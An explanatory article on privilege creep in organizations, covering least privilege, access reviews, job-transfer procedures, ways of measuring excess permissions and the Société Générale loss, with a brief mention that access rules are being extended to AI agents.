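# Privilege creep and periodic access reviews: how organizations remove permissions people no longer need, and whether the same procedures suit AI agents

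## Why employees gather permissions and rarely lose them

Privilege creep is the build-up of computer access that people once needed and no longer do. An employee who changes jobs within an organization gets the access the new job requires and often keeps the access from the old one. After some years, one person can read files, change records and approve transactions unrelated to their present work. NIST's *Personnel / User Issues*, a chapter of the US standards agency's 1995 computer security handbook, describes the pattern as "authorization creep". The problem now also concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, extends its rules on authorising and monitoring users to these agents.

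### Accounts, permissions and roles

An account is a user's identity in a computer system, usually a user name plus a password or other proof that the right person is using it. A permission lets one account do one thing in one system. For example, reading a customer's file and changing it require separate permissions. Administrators grant and revoke permissions, which people in the trade often call entitlements.

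Sinclair and Smith's 2008 study, *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, draws on conversations with security staff in finance, health care and other industries. It describes the usual way to picture permissions, as a table with a row for every user and a column for every resource, where each box lists what that user may do with that resource. A company with 10,000 employees and 300 systems has three million boxes. Nobody can sensibly fill them in one at a time, so many organizations use roles, which are named bundles of permissions given to everyone who does a certain job. NIST's handbook called a role a "profile".

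Suppose a finance office pays suppliers in three steps. Someone adds the supplier and its bank details to the system, someone enters the invoice, and someone approves the payment. The invoice clerk role needs two permissions, one to look up suppliers and one to enter invoices.

Security staff still cite the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A clerk should therefore not be given permission to change bank details just in case it is ever useful. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards. If a supplier's account number turns out to be wrong and only two people can change bank details, the office has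 two people to ask.

Separation of duties means that no one person may hold two permissions that together allow undetected fraud or error. For example, someone who can both add suppliers and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated a closely related principle with a bank safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys. If different people hold the keys, one dishonest or careless person can't compromise the box alone. Separation of duties is harder to check than least privilege, which a manager can check one permission at a time, because each permission can look reasonable until it is compared with the others.

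### One employee, four changes

Suppose a company hires Ruth as an invoice clerk. Her manager is not sure what access she needs, so he asks the IT department to give her whatever her colleague Owen has. Owen has the invoice clerk role, but he can also export the whole supplier file because he once prepared the year-end reports. Ruth can now export the file too, although she will never prepare those reports.

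In her second year, the company moves its supplier records to a new system, and Ruth spends three months correcting them. She needs permission to add suppliers and edit their bank details. The project manager requests it in the morning, and IT grants it by the afternoon. When the project ends, the project manager moves on to other work. The request had no end date, and nobody thinks to tell IT that the corrections are finished, so Ruth keeps the permission. NIST's handbook discusses a similar case, in which one employee covers for another on sick leave, and advises granting the extra access sparingly, watching it carefully and removing it promptly.

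Next she transfers to purchasing, where her new manager requests permission for her to place orders. Her old manager sensibly asks that she keep her invoice access for a few weeks so that she can help her successor. After those weeks, nobody removes the access. Her old manager no longer supervises her, her new manager doesn't know what access an invoice clerk has, and the personnel department's record of the transfer doesn't list permissions. According to NIST's handbook, privilege creep typically starts this way, when an organization grants the permissions for a new position without removing those for the old one.

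Two years later Ruth is promoted and returns to finance as the supervisor who approves payments. Her account can now add a supplier, enter its invoice and approve the payment. A manager approved each of those permissions for a good reason, but nobody ever decided that one person should hold all of them.

Even if Ruth is honest, her combination of permissions is a risk, because a thief who obtains her password can control every step of a payment. NSA and CISA's *Identity and Access Management* (2023), a guide from two US agencies responsible for cybersecurity, makes the same argument for controlling access in general. Limiting permissions cannot prevent someone from stealing an account or an insider from abusing one, but it reduces what either can do.

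*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, a 2009 interview study by Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, recounts a case from a press report. An employee of the French bank Société Générale moved from a compliance job, in which he monitored trading, to a job as a trader. He kept access rights from the first job and made trades far beyond company policy, and in 2008 the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion. It is hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to the leftover access, because the account also mentions knowledge he had gained in compliance, which he would have kept even if the bank had revoked his old permissions.

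### Why granting is easier than removing

If Ruth cannot open the purchasing system on her first morning in the department, she notices within minutes and her manager telephones IT. If she can still enter invoices, nothing alerts anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder observed the same difference in protection software. They wrote that a mistake that refuses legitimate access comes to light quickly, while one that allows improper access "may go unnoticed in normal use". They concluded that a system should refuse access by default and allow it only for a stated reason. That rule helps when a permission is first granted, but it does not remove a permission whose reason was good in March and had lapsed by June.

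Nearly fifty years later, Shen, Shan and Zhou noted in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when a system denies their requests, but rarely notice or complain about permissions they should not have. Organizations may learn of these permissions only after an attacker has used them.

The pressure to end a complaint also leads administrators to grant more access than the person needs. In one of the researchers' examples, a volunteer needs to read a single year's applications on a web server. The administrator could write a new rule for that year's folder, but it is quicker to open the folder for all years or to add the volunteer to the staff group, which brings further permissions. In their experiment, 20 people (11 professionals and 9 graduate students) worked on five real cases of wrongly refused access. Without help, 44% of their repairs were insecure. When the researchers' software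 listed the possible repairs and what each would open up, the share fell to 2%. This was a small test of the researchers' own tool, but the size of the drop suggests that many over-grants happen because the administrator does not see a narrower way to resolve the complaint.

NIST's handbook warned that when access requests take a long time, users ask for more than they need to avoid another wait later.

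Removing permissions has none of this urgency, and it requires more knowledge, because somebody has to find out that the need has ended. Bauer and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators in five organizations and found that the people who know when access should change are usually not the people who can change it. Six of the administrators described personnel changes that nobody had told them about. One network administrator disables an account as soon as he hears that its owner has left, then gets complaints because the department had meant to let the next person use it. Most of the interviews concerned doors and swipe cards, and none took place in a for-profit company, so the study is better evidence of how removal fails than of how often it fails.

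Someone also has to know which permissions an employee no longer needs. Sinclair and Smith heard from several organizations that managers reading a list of an employee's permissions often cannot tell which ones the work requires. In one organization, employees could not do this for their own jobs. These are anonymous anecdotes, as Sinclair and Smith acknowledge, but they are plausible. Ruth knows that she clicks a button marked "order", but she has never had a reason to learn which four permissions make it work.

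Administrators also have reason to fear blame for removing permissions. Those in the interview study worried that others would hold them responsible for whatever state the permissions were in, and they kept the emails in which people had requested changes as proof. Such emails protect an administrator who grants a permission, but one who removes a permission on their own judgement usually has none. Nobody sees the misuse that a removal prevents, but if the payment run fails the next morning, everyone will know whose change caused it.

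Laziness is not the only reason organizations leave excess permissions in place. Sinclair and Smith report that several medical institutions let any logged-in clinician see any patient's data, because wrongly refusing access can kill a patient. They also found that employees with too little access borrow one another's passwords. Cutting permissions too far can therefore create excess access that isn't on any list and that nobody can revoke. A manager who must get today's work done knows that a missing permission will disrupt it, whereas an excess permission carries a small chance of a large loss, probably to someone else.

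In his 2009 essay *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, Schneier writes that organizations lean towards granting too much access because finishing the job matters most to them, and that access is "almost never revoked once it's been granted". He cites research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's business school, who could predict how long someone had worked at a large organization from how much access they had. That pattern would be expected if every job change adds permissions and few remove any. Seniority could also explain some of it, since people who have stayed longer often hold jobs that need more access, and Schneier's short summary does not separate the two explanations. Johnson also recorded 1,000 role changes in three months in a business group of 3,000 people, which suggests how often organizations have occasion to remove permissions.

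### Three kinds of excess access

An excess permission is one that its holder does not need for their current work. Excess permissions arise in three ways, although people often speak as though they all accumulated gradually over the years.

**Access left over from earlier work** is privilege creep in the strict sense. Ruth's permissions to edit bank details and enter invoices are both examples. She once needed each of them, and when an event ended that need, the organization failed to act on it. Removing them takes some judgement, because Ruth is still an employee and someone has to decide which permissions she should keep.

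**Access left after departure** also results from a failure to remove permissions, but this one is easier to fix in principle. An employee who resigns no longer needs any access, so the company can close the account without sorting through its permissions. If the account stays open, it has no owner who might notice a strange login. NSA and CISA list the takeover of former employees' accounts among the techniques attackers frequently use.

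**Access can also be too broad from the first day.** Ruth's first account came with the right to export the supplier file, which she never needed. This happens when someone sets up an account by copying a colleague's access, when a role covers everything any of its holders might need, or when a system offers no permission narrower than the whole database.

Schneier's example of an access failure, from Britain in 2007, is close to this last kind. An employee of the tax authority had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records from a database of the country's children. It was easier to copy the entire database of 25 million people than to select the sample, so he copied everything onto disks and mailed them, and they disappeared in the post. Nothing in Schneier's account suggests that the employee had changed jobs or that his access was out of date, so removing outdated permissions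 promptly would not have helped, though a permission that only let him export a sample might have.

The three are easy to confuse because they look alike on paper. A printout of Ruth's permissions lists the supplier export beside the invoice entry, but doesn't show that she used one daily for two years and never used the other. An organization could handle every transfer and resignation perfectly and still have many excess permissions, so a high estimate of excess doesn't necessarily mean that organizations handle these events badly.

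### Two remedies

Under the joiner-mover-leaver process, an organization grants, changes and removes access when someone is hired, changes job or leaves. In an access review, a responsible person goes through the existing permissions at set intervals and confirms or revokes each one.

Official guidance asks organizations to remove access when the need for it ends and to check periodically whether the remaining access is still needed. The Australian Signals Directorate's manual requires them to remove or suspend access on the same day the need ends, such as when someone's duties change. They must also disable privileged access, which lets an account alter or bypass security controls, after 12 months unless someone has reconfirmed it. NIST's handbook recommended in 1995 that the manager of each application review all its users' access every month and sign the list. It explained that technical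 staff could not do this alone because they can only verify that people have the access their managers originally specified. Often only the application manager knows whether the work still requires that access.

The joiner-mover-leaver process can remove permissions left over from earlier jobs and close the accounts of people who have left, provided that someone who can act on the change hears about it. It does not catch access that was too broad from the start, because no later event draws attention to it. A review can in principle catch all three kinds, including permissions left behind by a missed transfer, but only if the reviewer recognizes excess permissions and does not simply approve the whole list.

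## Measuring how much access is excess

To measure excess, an organization has to compare the permissions it has granted with the permissions people need. It can get the first list from its systems, but usually nobody has written down the second. In a dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern (2026) notes that organizations seldom keep their rules about who should have what in a structured form, so finding errors takes a lot of manual work and often goes wrong. One senior security professional told Sinclair and Smith that it was ludicrous to gather managers and users to chart all the access they required. He thought they didn't have the time and couldn't capture every nuance of the work even if they did. In practice, anyone measuring excess therefore has to estimate what people need.

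### Granted access against needed access

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) sorts each pairing of a person with a permission into a two-by-two table, based on whether the person has the permission and whether they need it. Suppose Ruth's finance office has 10 people and 20 possible permissions, making 200 pairings.

| | Granted | Not granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
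| **Needed** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Not needed** | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The office has 15 excess permissions and 5 missing ones, so somebody cannot do part of their job. The false discovery rate is the number of excess grants divided by all grants, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. Dividing the same 15 by the 150 pairings that nobody needs gives 10%, so a percentage of excess is hard to interpret without its denominator.

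An office could reduce its false discovery rate to zero by revoking every doubtful permission. Suppose the office in this example removes all 15 excess permissions and, by mistake, 10 that people need. The staff now have only 35 of the 50 permissions they need. To guard against this, Baumer and colleagues add a second measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of needed permissions that people have and the share of unneeded permissions that they lack. Both shares are 90% before the clean-up, so balanced accuracy is also 90%. Afterwards the shares are 70% and 100%, so balanced accuracy drops to 85%. By their definition, a review improves matters only if it lowers the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy.

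Filling in the table requires knowing what access people need. Baumer and colleagues knew this in their experiment because they had invented the department whose access the participants reviewed. A real organization has to estimate need, which it can do in four ways.

### Asking people who know the work

Organizations usually measure excess access by asking managers or the employees themselves. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study by Sinclair, Smith, Eric Johnson and colleagues at Dartmouth College, describes a large attempt. The researchers visited retail and investment banks several times, and some of them spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. That bank was finishing a review of every application relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting.

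The bank's employees first reviewed their own permissions and gave up those they knew they did not need. This reduced their access to whole applications by 15%, more than the security staff had expected. The employees knew their managers would check the same list next, so they had a reason to look careful. By the end of the review, most employees had lost 30–50% of their active permissions.

The 30–50% figure overstates the bank's excess access by an unknown amount, because some of the permissions people lost were ones they needed. Application owners had written unclear descriptions, or none at all, and some users did not know that the green button they clicked every day launched the application on the list. In other cases, one application depended on another, but the list did not show this.

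The figure may also understate the excess, because some business units showed little interest in the review, and reviewers tend to confirm a permission when they are unsure. In their 2022 literature survey, *Optimization of Access Control Policies*, Kern, Baumer and colleagues point out that an existing permission has probably already been approved, so a reviewer has grounds to assume that somebody had a good reason for it.

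People's needs also changed during the review. In one group at the bank, 158 users changed jobs within a few weeks. The security staff could finish only by taking a snapshot of everyone's permissions and updating it a few times. A manager's answer could therefore match the snapshot but already be out of date.

### Comparing permissions with their use

An organization can also use access logs, which record who used which permission and when, to find permissions that people held but did not use during a chosen period, such as the past year. Those permissions become candidates for removal. Kern and colleagues consider this a good way to find large numbers of excess permissions that reviewers have overlooked, especially those left over from earlier work.

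The weakness is that people need some permissions they rarely use. Kern and colleagues give the example of a report that someone creates once a year. If the organization looks back 90 days, the permission for that report will seem excess for about three quarters of the year. If it looks back 13 months, it will see that the permission was used, but it will also treat Ruth's invoice access as needed for more than a year after she last used it, so no period suits both cases. A deputy who can approve payments if the supervisor falls ill may go several years without doing so and still need the permission.

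The method also fails when somebody uses an excess permission. If Ruth keeps entering invoices out of habit, or a thief enters them from her account, the logs show regular activity and the permission looks necessary. Logs that include refused requests can help find missing permissions, though a refused request may only mean someone tried to open a file they shouldn't read.

Many organizations don't have the logs. They could get complete ones if every application requested permission from a central service before each action, but in some systems the service would have to respond almost immediately to every button click. Kern and colleagues doubt that this is worthwhile, and many applications don't support it. The alternative is to collect logs from each application separately, but applications differ in what they record. Microsoft Exchange, an e-mail system, keeps detailed records of how people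 use distribution lists. SAP's business software provides totals of how often people run each transaction. Many other products provide neither detailed records nor totals.

Access logs also let an employer see what its staff do and when, so privacy law and agreements with employee representatives may restrict their use. Kern and colleagues suggest that an organization may have to limit such monitoring to its most critical areas, such as administrators' accounts or a banking system. It would then know very little about excess access among its clerks, and it could not safely assume that what it finds among administrators also applies to them.

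### Comparing people with their colleagues

If eleven people work as invoice clerks and only one of them can edit bank details, that permission is worth questioning. This comparison requires only the current list of permissions and facts such as each person's job title and department, which most organizations already have.

Comparing people with their colleagues works best when excess access is unusual. Sinclair and colleagues found that banks often set up new and transferred employees by copying the access of "the most well-endowed person in the department". Suppose Ruth's office did this for several years. Everyone there could then export the supplier file, though almost none of them need to, and a clerk who could not export it would look like the outlier. Software that suggests permissions by comparing colleagues might even recommend giving the clerk that access. Kern warns that methods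 that rely only on present data reproduce the errors in it, and that finding outliers exposes only a fairly small part of the inaccurate permissions.

The method also raises false alarms. The only clerk who deals with foreign suppliers may need a permission that no other clerk has. If the personnel records are out of date, the software will compare people with the wrong colleagues, and someone who moved to purchasing last month will look like an invoice clerk with unusual extra permissions.

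### Reading the history of grants and removals

Systems that manage access usually keep a log of changes, which records when each person joined, changed department, and gained or lost each permission. Kern argues that these change logs are much easier to obtain than access logs, because regulations require many companies to show how their employees got their permissions.

Suppose people who move from the invoice team to purchasing nearly always lose the invoice clerk role within a few days. Software can derive this rule from the many past moves in the log. Ruth made the same move but kept the role, which breaks the rule, so someone can look into it.

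Kern and colleagues tested the idea at a large maker of pharmaceutical technology, which had 13,801 roles and 35,559 digital identities (its records of individual users). They picked out the job changes in the company's logs and used a program to search for rules linking a change in someone's job details to roles gained or lost. The company's experts reviewed selected rules and found them plausible. The researchers then used 20 rules with a confidence of at least 95%, meaning the predicted result followed in at least 95% of the cases where the rule applied. They found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted these rules.

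The experts checked some of the 1,157 and agreed that they included likely cases of excess access. Checking them all would have taken too much work, so nobody established how many were excess. The number cannot serve as an estimate of the company's excess access. It could be too high, because even a good rule has legitimate exceptions, or too low, because 20 rules can cover only a small part of 13,801 roles. The case study has also had less scrutiny than the method, because the researchers left it out of their published conference paper for lack of space. Kern summarizes it in the dissertation.

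Kern also argues that the permissions people receive when they join are a good guide to what they need, since nothing has had time to accumulate. That is reasonable for access left over from earlier work, but it doesn't account for the copying that Sinclair and colleagues saw in the banks. Ruth could export the supplier file from her first day, and that permission would not look suspicious in a change log, because it arrived with all her others. Her permission to edit bank details is also hard to find. It came with a three-month project, and when the project ended neither her department nor her job title changed, so the log has no event to mark when she stopped needing it.

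### What the published figures count

According to Schneier, who doesn't explain the method, Johnson estimated that 50–90% of employees in large organizations have more access than they should. The Dartmouth field study, which Johnson co-wrote, uses the same range for a narrower claim. People at the banks told the researchers of examples in which 50–90% of those with access to a particular data store also had old access they no longer needed. Johnson may have had other evidence for the broader claim. If not, he generalized to large organizations from a few examples that people probably mentioned because they were bad.

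Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions is excess in medium-sized and large organizations. Their answers averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Six of the experts were consultants, one was an engineer who builds access management tools, and three managed access inside a company. All ten worked in Germany and had at least five years' experience. The researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells the access review software the team used in its experiment.

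These practitioners have seen far more lists of permissions than most people, so their estimate deserves some weight. But the standard deviation measures only how much they disagreed with one another. Ten people in the same trade can agree closely and still be wrong, and nobody compared their answers with a count in a real organization. A later paper in Kern's dissertation cites the figure as "more than 20%" and attributes it to practitioners without mentioning that there were ten.

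Johnson's 22.8% is a share of people and the experts' 50–90% is a share of permissions, so the two figures don't contradict each other. One excess permission is enough to make a person over-entitled. In Ruth's office, 15 of the 60 permissions are excess, so the false discovery rate is 25%, but the share of staff who are over-entitled depends on who holds those 15. If eight of the ten employees hold at least one, 80% of the staff are over-entitled. If two employees hold all of them, only 20% are.

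The share of people with excess permissions can be much higher than the share of permissions that are excess, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 22.8% of permissions are excess and that they are distributed among people at random. The chance that someone with *n* permissions has no excess is then 0.772ⁿ. Among people with three permissions, 54% would have at least one excess permission, and among people with ten, 92% would. Users at the investment bank had hundreds. In practice, excess is not random and probably collects on people who have changed jobs often, so the true share of over-entitled people would be lower. Still, the experts and Johnson could both be right, or both wrong, and neither figure is evidence for the other.

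The same gap appears with software accounts. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reports that 47.7% of 789 cloud applications had more permissions than they needed. But it also reports that the applications together held 538,390 permissions and required 1,896, which would make more than 99% of the permissions excess.

A figure based on access logs would count unused permissions. It would include the permission someone needs for the yearly report and leave out every excess permission that somebody still uses. The bank's 30–50% counts permissions that people removed, including some they turned out to need.

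Even two counts of permissions may not measure the same thing, because systems divide access differently. One application may have a single permission for "suppliers" where another has twelve. A count also ignores differences in risk. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* puts the number of permissions that customers can grant on cloud platforms at over 40,000 and rates more than half of them as high-risk. A staff member at the investment bank told the researchers that cutting Alice's permissions by twice as much as Bob's did not mean they had cut her risk by twice as much.

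### Checking a vendor's survey

In June 2025 CloudEagle.ai, which sells software for managing access to online applications, published a press release titled *1 in 2 Employees Have Excessive Privileged Access*. It is based on a survey of 1,000 chief information officers and chief information security officers, a hundred times as many people as Baumer and colleagues asked, so the result looks much more solid.

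The headline figure is a share of employees, so it is comparable to Johnson's estimate, not to the 22.8%. But the survey asked executives, and an executive in a large company is unlikely to know what each employee's work requires. At best the figure is an average of 1,000 guesses, and it is not clear that it is even that. Help Net Security's *Most AI and SaaS apps are outside IT’s control* lists two findings from the report, that 1 in 2 employees have excessive privileges and that 50% "admit privilege creep is common". The second is a share of the executives. An executive can truthfully agree that privilege creep is common whether a tenth or nine tenths of the company's staff have excess access.

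Another figure from the survey, 48%, has been reported as both kinds of share. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* states under its headline that 48% of former staff keep their credentials for months after leaving, but further down it says that 48% of leaders admit former staff still have access. The vendor's own page, *48% of Former Employees Still Have SaaS Access Months After Leaving* (2026), uses the first, more alarming claim. The "1 in 2" figure may come from a similar mix-up.

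The wording also shifts between "privileged access" and "excessive privileges". Privileged access is the power to alter or bypass security controls, and most employees never have it. If half of all employees had too much of it, that would be far more serious than if half could read a few folders they no longer need. The survey is reasonable evidence that many executives worry about excess access, but it can't show how much there is.

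### Whether excess grows over time

These figures all describe excess at one moment. Privilege creep is a claim that access accumulates over the years, and there is little direct evidence for that. Johnson was able to predict length of service from access, but by comparing employees who had been there for different lengths of time, not by following the same employees over time. IT staff at the banks joked to Sinclair and colleagues that you could trace a person's career through their permissions, because these rarely decreased after a promotion or transfer. The joke is consistent with Johnson's result, but both come from the same circle of researchers, and neither is reported with figures.

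Kern and colleagues write that researchers have documented that access rules gradually get worse when nobody maintains them. They name causes, such as administrators who grant too much access and roles that multiply, but don't give a rate at which excess access builds up.

Change logs would allow a better test, because they can cover the same people for years. Kern expects them to contain more grants than removals, but the case study used them to look for present errors and does not report how many permissions the company's employees gained and lost each year. Even that count could show only that access grows, and some of the growth would come from people taking on more work. To show that excess grows, researchers would have to compare the permissions a group of employees held with the permissions they needed, both when they were hired and some years later.

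## Changing access when someone is hired or changes job

When an organization hires or transfers someone, it knows that the person's access has to change and roughly when. A new employee starts with no access, so the organization has to grant only the permissions the job requires. A transfer is harder because the organization has to add some permissions and remove others while the person keeps working.

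### From the personnel record to the first login

The personnel department usually starts by recording the new employee's job title, department, manager and start date. Software reads the record and assigns the role that matches the job. The manager then requests any other permissions the employee needs, the person responsible for each application approves or refuses the request, and an administrator makes the change.

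In *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, Kern, Baumer and colleagues interviewed access specialists at a banking group, a pharmaceutical company, an insurer, a retailer and a small software firm. All five companies assigned roles automatically based on employees' details, but also granted some permissions directly to individuals. Many grants needed approval from a formal owner, who did not always know enough to judge the request.

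Automatic assignment relies on the personnel record, so if the record has the wrong job title, the software will grant the wrong role. The change also has to reach every system the person uses. *Access Rights Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Banoczi, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes companies where the personnel department keeps the job details, IT administrators manage accounts, and business units control access to their own data, all in separate systems. In such a company, a transfer can take effect in one system and never reach another.

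The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, builds example security systems from commercial products. One of its draft guides proposes a central system that passes each change in access to all the existing systems, keeps a log, and shows everything a person can access. The team built it for a simulated bank and designed it around hiring, promotions, transfers and departures. The simulation is good evidence that the products can work together, but only a trial in a real bank could show how many leftover permissions they would catch.

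### The arithmetic of a transfer

Suppose Tom handles claims at an insurance company and transfers to the complaints department. His old job needs 40 permissions and his new one needs 35. The two jobs share 15, such as permission to look up a customer. IT should grant the 20 permissions that only the new job needs and remove the 25 that only the old job needs.

| What IT does | Tom holds | Excess | Missing |
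|---|---|---|---|
| Grants 20 and removes 25 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Grants 20 and removes none | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Grants 20 and removes all 40 old ones | 20 | 0 | 15 |

If IT only adds permissions, Tom no longer needs 25 of his 60 (42%). If IT removes every permission from his old job, he cannot look up a customer. An administrator who has taken a few calls about lost access may well decide that removing nothing is safer.

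The excess grows with each badly handled move. Suppose Tom later moves to a third job that also needs 35 permissions, 15 of which he already holds. If IT again removes nothing, he will have 80 permissions, 45 more than he needs.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers transfers in a control called PS-5. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security* includes it among the requirements for cloud services that US government agencies use. The control has four parts:

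- Review whether the person still needs their current access to systems and buildings.
- Start the transfer procedure within a set time.
- Change the access to match any change in need.
- Notify the relevant staff within a set time.

NIST lets each organization choose the two time limits. FedRAMP sets both at 24 hours, according to Cloudaware's copy of the control, *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*.

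Those limits apply to starting the procedure and notifying people, but there is no deadline for changing the access. The insurer could meet both limits by opening a request and e-mailing an administrator on the day Tom moves, and still leave his 25 old permissions in place for months. The Australian government's manual is stricter and requires removal on the day the need ends.

### Adding a four-week handover

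Tom may still need his old access after he moves. His former team might ask him to finish his open claims and help his successor for four weeks. If IT removes the 25 permissions on the day he moves, either the claims are delayed or Tom borrows someone's password.

One company told Kern and colleagues that employees who change departments often carry on with old tasks for a while, so it removes outdated access only after this transition. The researchers found that every company they interviewed put uninterrupted work first, and that access teams would often tolerate excess permissions when in doubt. A transition period is reasonable, but someone has to remember to remove the old access when it ends, and by then the employee's former manager is busy with other things.

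IT can solve this problem by setting an end date for the old permissions on the day of the transfer. Tom then holds 60 permissions for four weeks, all of which he needs. On day 28 the 25 old ones end automatically, leaving him with 35. Without an end date, he keeps all 60 until somebody removes the old ones. If that happens at a review a year after the transfer, he will have held 25 excess permissions for 337 days.

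Tom may also not need all of his old permissions during the handover. If he can finish his open claims with six of the 25, IT can remove the other 19 immediately, and he will hold 41 permissions during the handover.

If four weeks is too short, Tom will find that he can't open a claim, and his former manager will have to ask for an extension. This is a nuisance, but it is easier to fix than an excess permission that nobody notices.

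Some overlaps in access are unsafe even with an end date. When Ruth moved to purchasing and kept her invoice access, she could order goods and also enter the invoices for them. Having both permissions may break the separation of duties, even for a few weeks. Her old manager could have given her read-only access to invoices, or asked her to sit beside her successor and explain the work.

### Roles or individual grants

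Roles make removal much easier. If all 40 of Tom's old permissions come from the claims handler role, an administrator can take away the role in one step. Tom keeps the 15 shared permissions as long as his new role includes them and the system bases his access on all his current roles.

Now suppose only 32 of the 40 permissions came from the old role, including all the shared ones. Tom's manager requested the other eight individually over the years. Removing the old role takes away 17 of the 25 excess permissions and leaves the eight individual ones, so Tom ends up with 43 permissions. The transfer looks complete because the only role on his account is the new one. To remove the other eight, the company needs a record of which job each was for.

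Two consultants, who had worked on access projects for about 60 companies between them, told Kern and colleagues that practically no company puts every permission into a role, and that doing so would be undesirable because it would create far too many roles. A claims handler who also deals with foreign hospitals would need a separate role, and so would one who trains new staff. The pharmaceutical company in Kern's case study already had about one role for every 2.6 digital identities.

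A company can keep the number of roles down by making each one broader, but then new employees start with permissions they don't need. It is probably better to use roles for what nearly everyone in a job needs and grant the rest individually, with a recorded reason. The drawback is that someone has to check the individual grants at every transfer.

Roles also need updating as the work changes. The specialists in the interviews were reluctant to change complicated roles because doing so took a lot of work and they feared making mistakes. An outdated role gives the same unnecessary permissions to every new person who receives it.

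### Who confirms that the old work has ended

Tom's former manager knows whether the handover is finished but gains little by reporting it. His new manager, like Ruth's, doesn't know what the old job required. The owner of the claims system knows what each permission does but may never have met Tom.

Two Texas universities divide the task differently in their local versions of PS-5. Under *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the hiring manager starts the process for new access and the former manager ends access the person no longer needs. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* makes the system's owner, the former manager "and/or" the new manager responsible for both checking and changing access.

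The Corpus Christi rule seems better, because one identifiable person has to ask for the removal. At Tarleton, each of the three could reasonably assume that one of the others had done it. Both are written rules, though, and only records of actual transfers would show whether managers follow them.

Relying on the former manager fails when that person has left or the department no longer exists. This is likely in a reorganization, when many people move at once. Changes in company structure, such as mergers of departments, were the most common reason Kern and colleagues heard for correcting access outside regular reviews. A company planning a merger could ask outgoing managers to set end dates for access while they still know who does what.

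### Moves that no personnel record shows

Software that changes access only after a job transfer isn't triggered when someone joins a project, as Ruth did, or covers for a sick colleague.

PS-5 does little about access granted for a short project or a week of cover. According to NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, it applies to permanent or long-term moves. The time limit for starting the procedure also runs from the formal transfer, and these temporary assignments don't involve one.

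Bauer and colleagues saw how informally an organization can arrange access for someone covering another person's job. While they were interviewing a network administrator, he got a call about an employee who was filling in for someone in another department and couldn't log in to that person's computer. He worked out the problem, decided whether she needed a temporary exception, and told his assistant what to do. This was quick and helpful, but it depended on his memory. His manager wanted him to write down what he knew, because nobody else would understand the system if he had an accident.

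The person who requests temporary access often knows when the work should end. Projects have planned finish dates and holiday cover has a return date, so the request form can have a required end date. Sick leave is less predictable, but a two-week grant that the manager can renew is still better than one with no end date. End dates only work if people make a formal request, and they may not bother if borrowing a password is faster.

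### What too little access costs

*How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) studied this behaviour through interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. The interviews covered compliance with security rules in general, and 75 of the employees brought up problems with access. The researchers recorded each problem, its causes and what people did about it.

Employees mentioned overly restrictive access 40 times, but 26 of those mentions concerned blocked websites, which have little to do with hiring or transfers. Other complaints apply directly to someone starting a new job, including the effort of requesting a change (15 mentions), the wait for it (14 mentions) and not knowing whom to ask.

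The researchers counted 58 mentions of ways around the restrictions. Password sharing was the most common, with 21 mentions. Employees also sent documents by e-mail or handed them over on disks when the recipient couldn't open the original. They generally disliked breaking the rules, but they had work to finish and the official procedure could take months.

A borrowed password can restore access that IT removed when someone changed jobs. Suppose IT has correctly reduced Tom to 35 permissions, and he borrows a claims handler's login to check one old claim. He can now use all 40 of that colleague's permissions, and the logs will record what he does under the colleague's name.

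The company shared documents through two systems, which allowed a comparison of central and local decisions. To open a shared folder, an employee filled in a form that their line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. To open a page on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, the employee clicked a link that e-mailed whoever managed the page.

Employees mentioned problems with the procedure more often for shared folders (59 times) than for SharePoint (29), but mentioned problems with the decisions more often for SharePoint (23) than for shared folders (9). Local managers could respond faster, but some had little security training and gave access too freely. A company that speeds up requests by letting each team decide may therefore end up with more excess access.

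These counts cover only what people chose to mention, and the employees who agreed to an interview may not have been typical. The counts therefore do not measure what share of staff borrow passwords, or how often a transfer leaves someone short of access. They are still a good reason for a company to speed up access requests before it tightens its rules for removing access.

### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

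Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, made enormous unauthorized bets on stock indexes and hid them behind fictitious trades. From 2000 to 2005 he had worked in the bank's middle office, which records and checks traders' deals, according to Risk.net's *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud*. In their introduction, Bauer and colleagues used the loss as an example of access that nobody removed after a transfer, but the official reports don't support that reading.

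In *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inspectors traced the trader Jérôme Kerviel's false entries to the front-office system, which traders used for their ordinary work. They did not attribute the entries to permissions from his old job. They found 947 fictitious trades that concealed risk and unrealized profits, another 115 that concealed profits he had already made, and at least nine false provisions, which are corrections to the calculated value of a trader's positions. CFO's *Trade secrets* gives a popular version of the story, in which Kerviel could still enter the back-office systems through his old logins.

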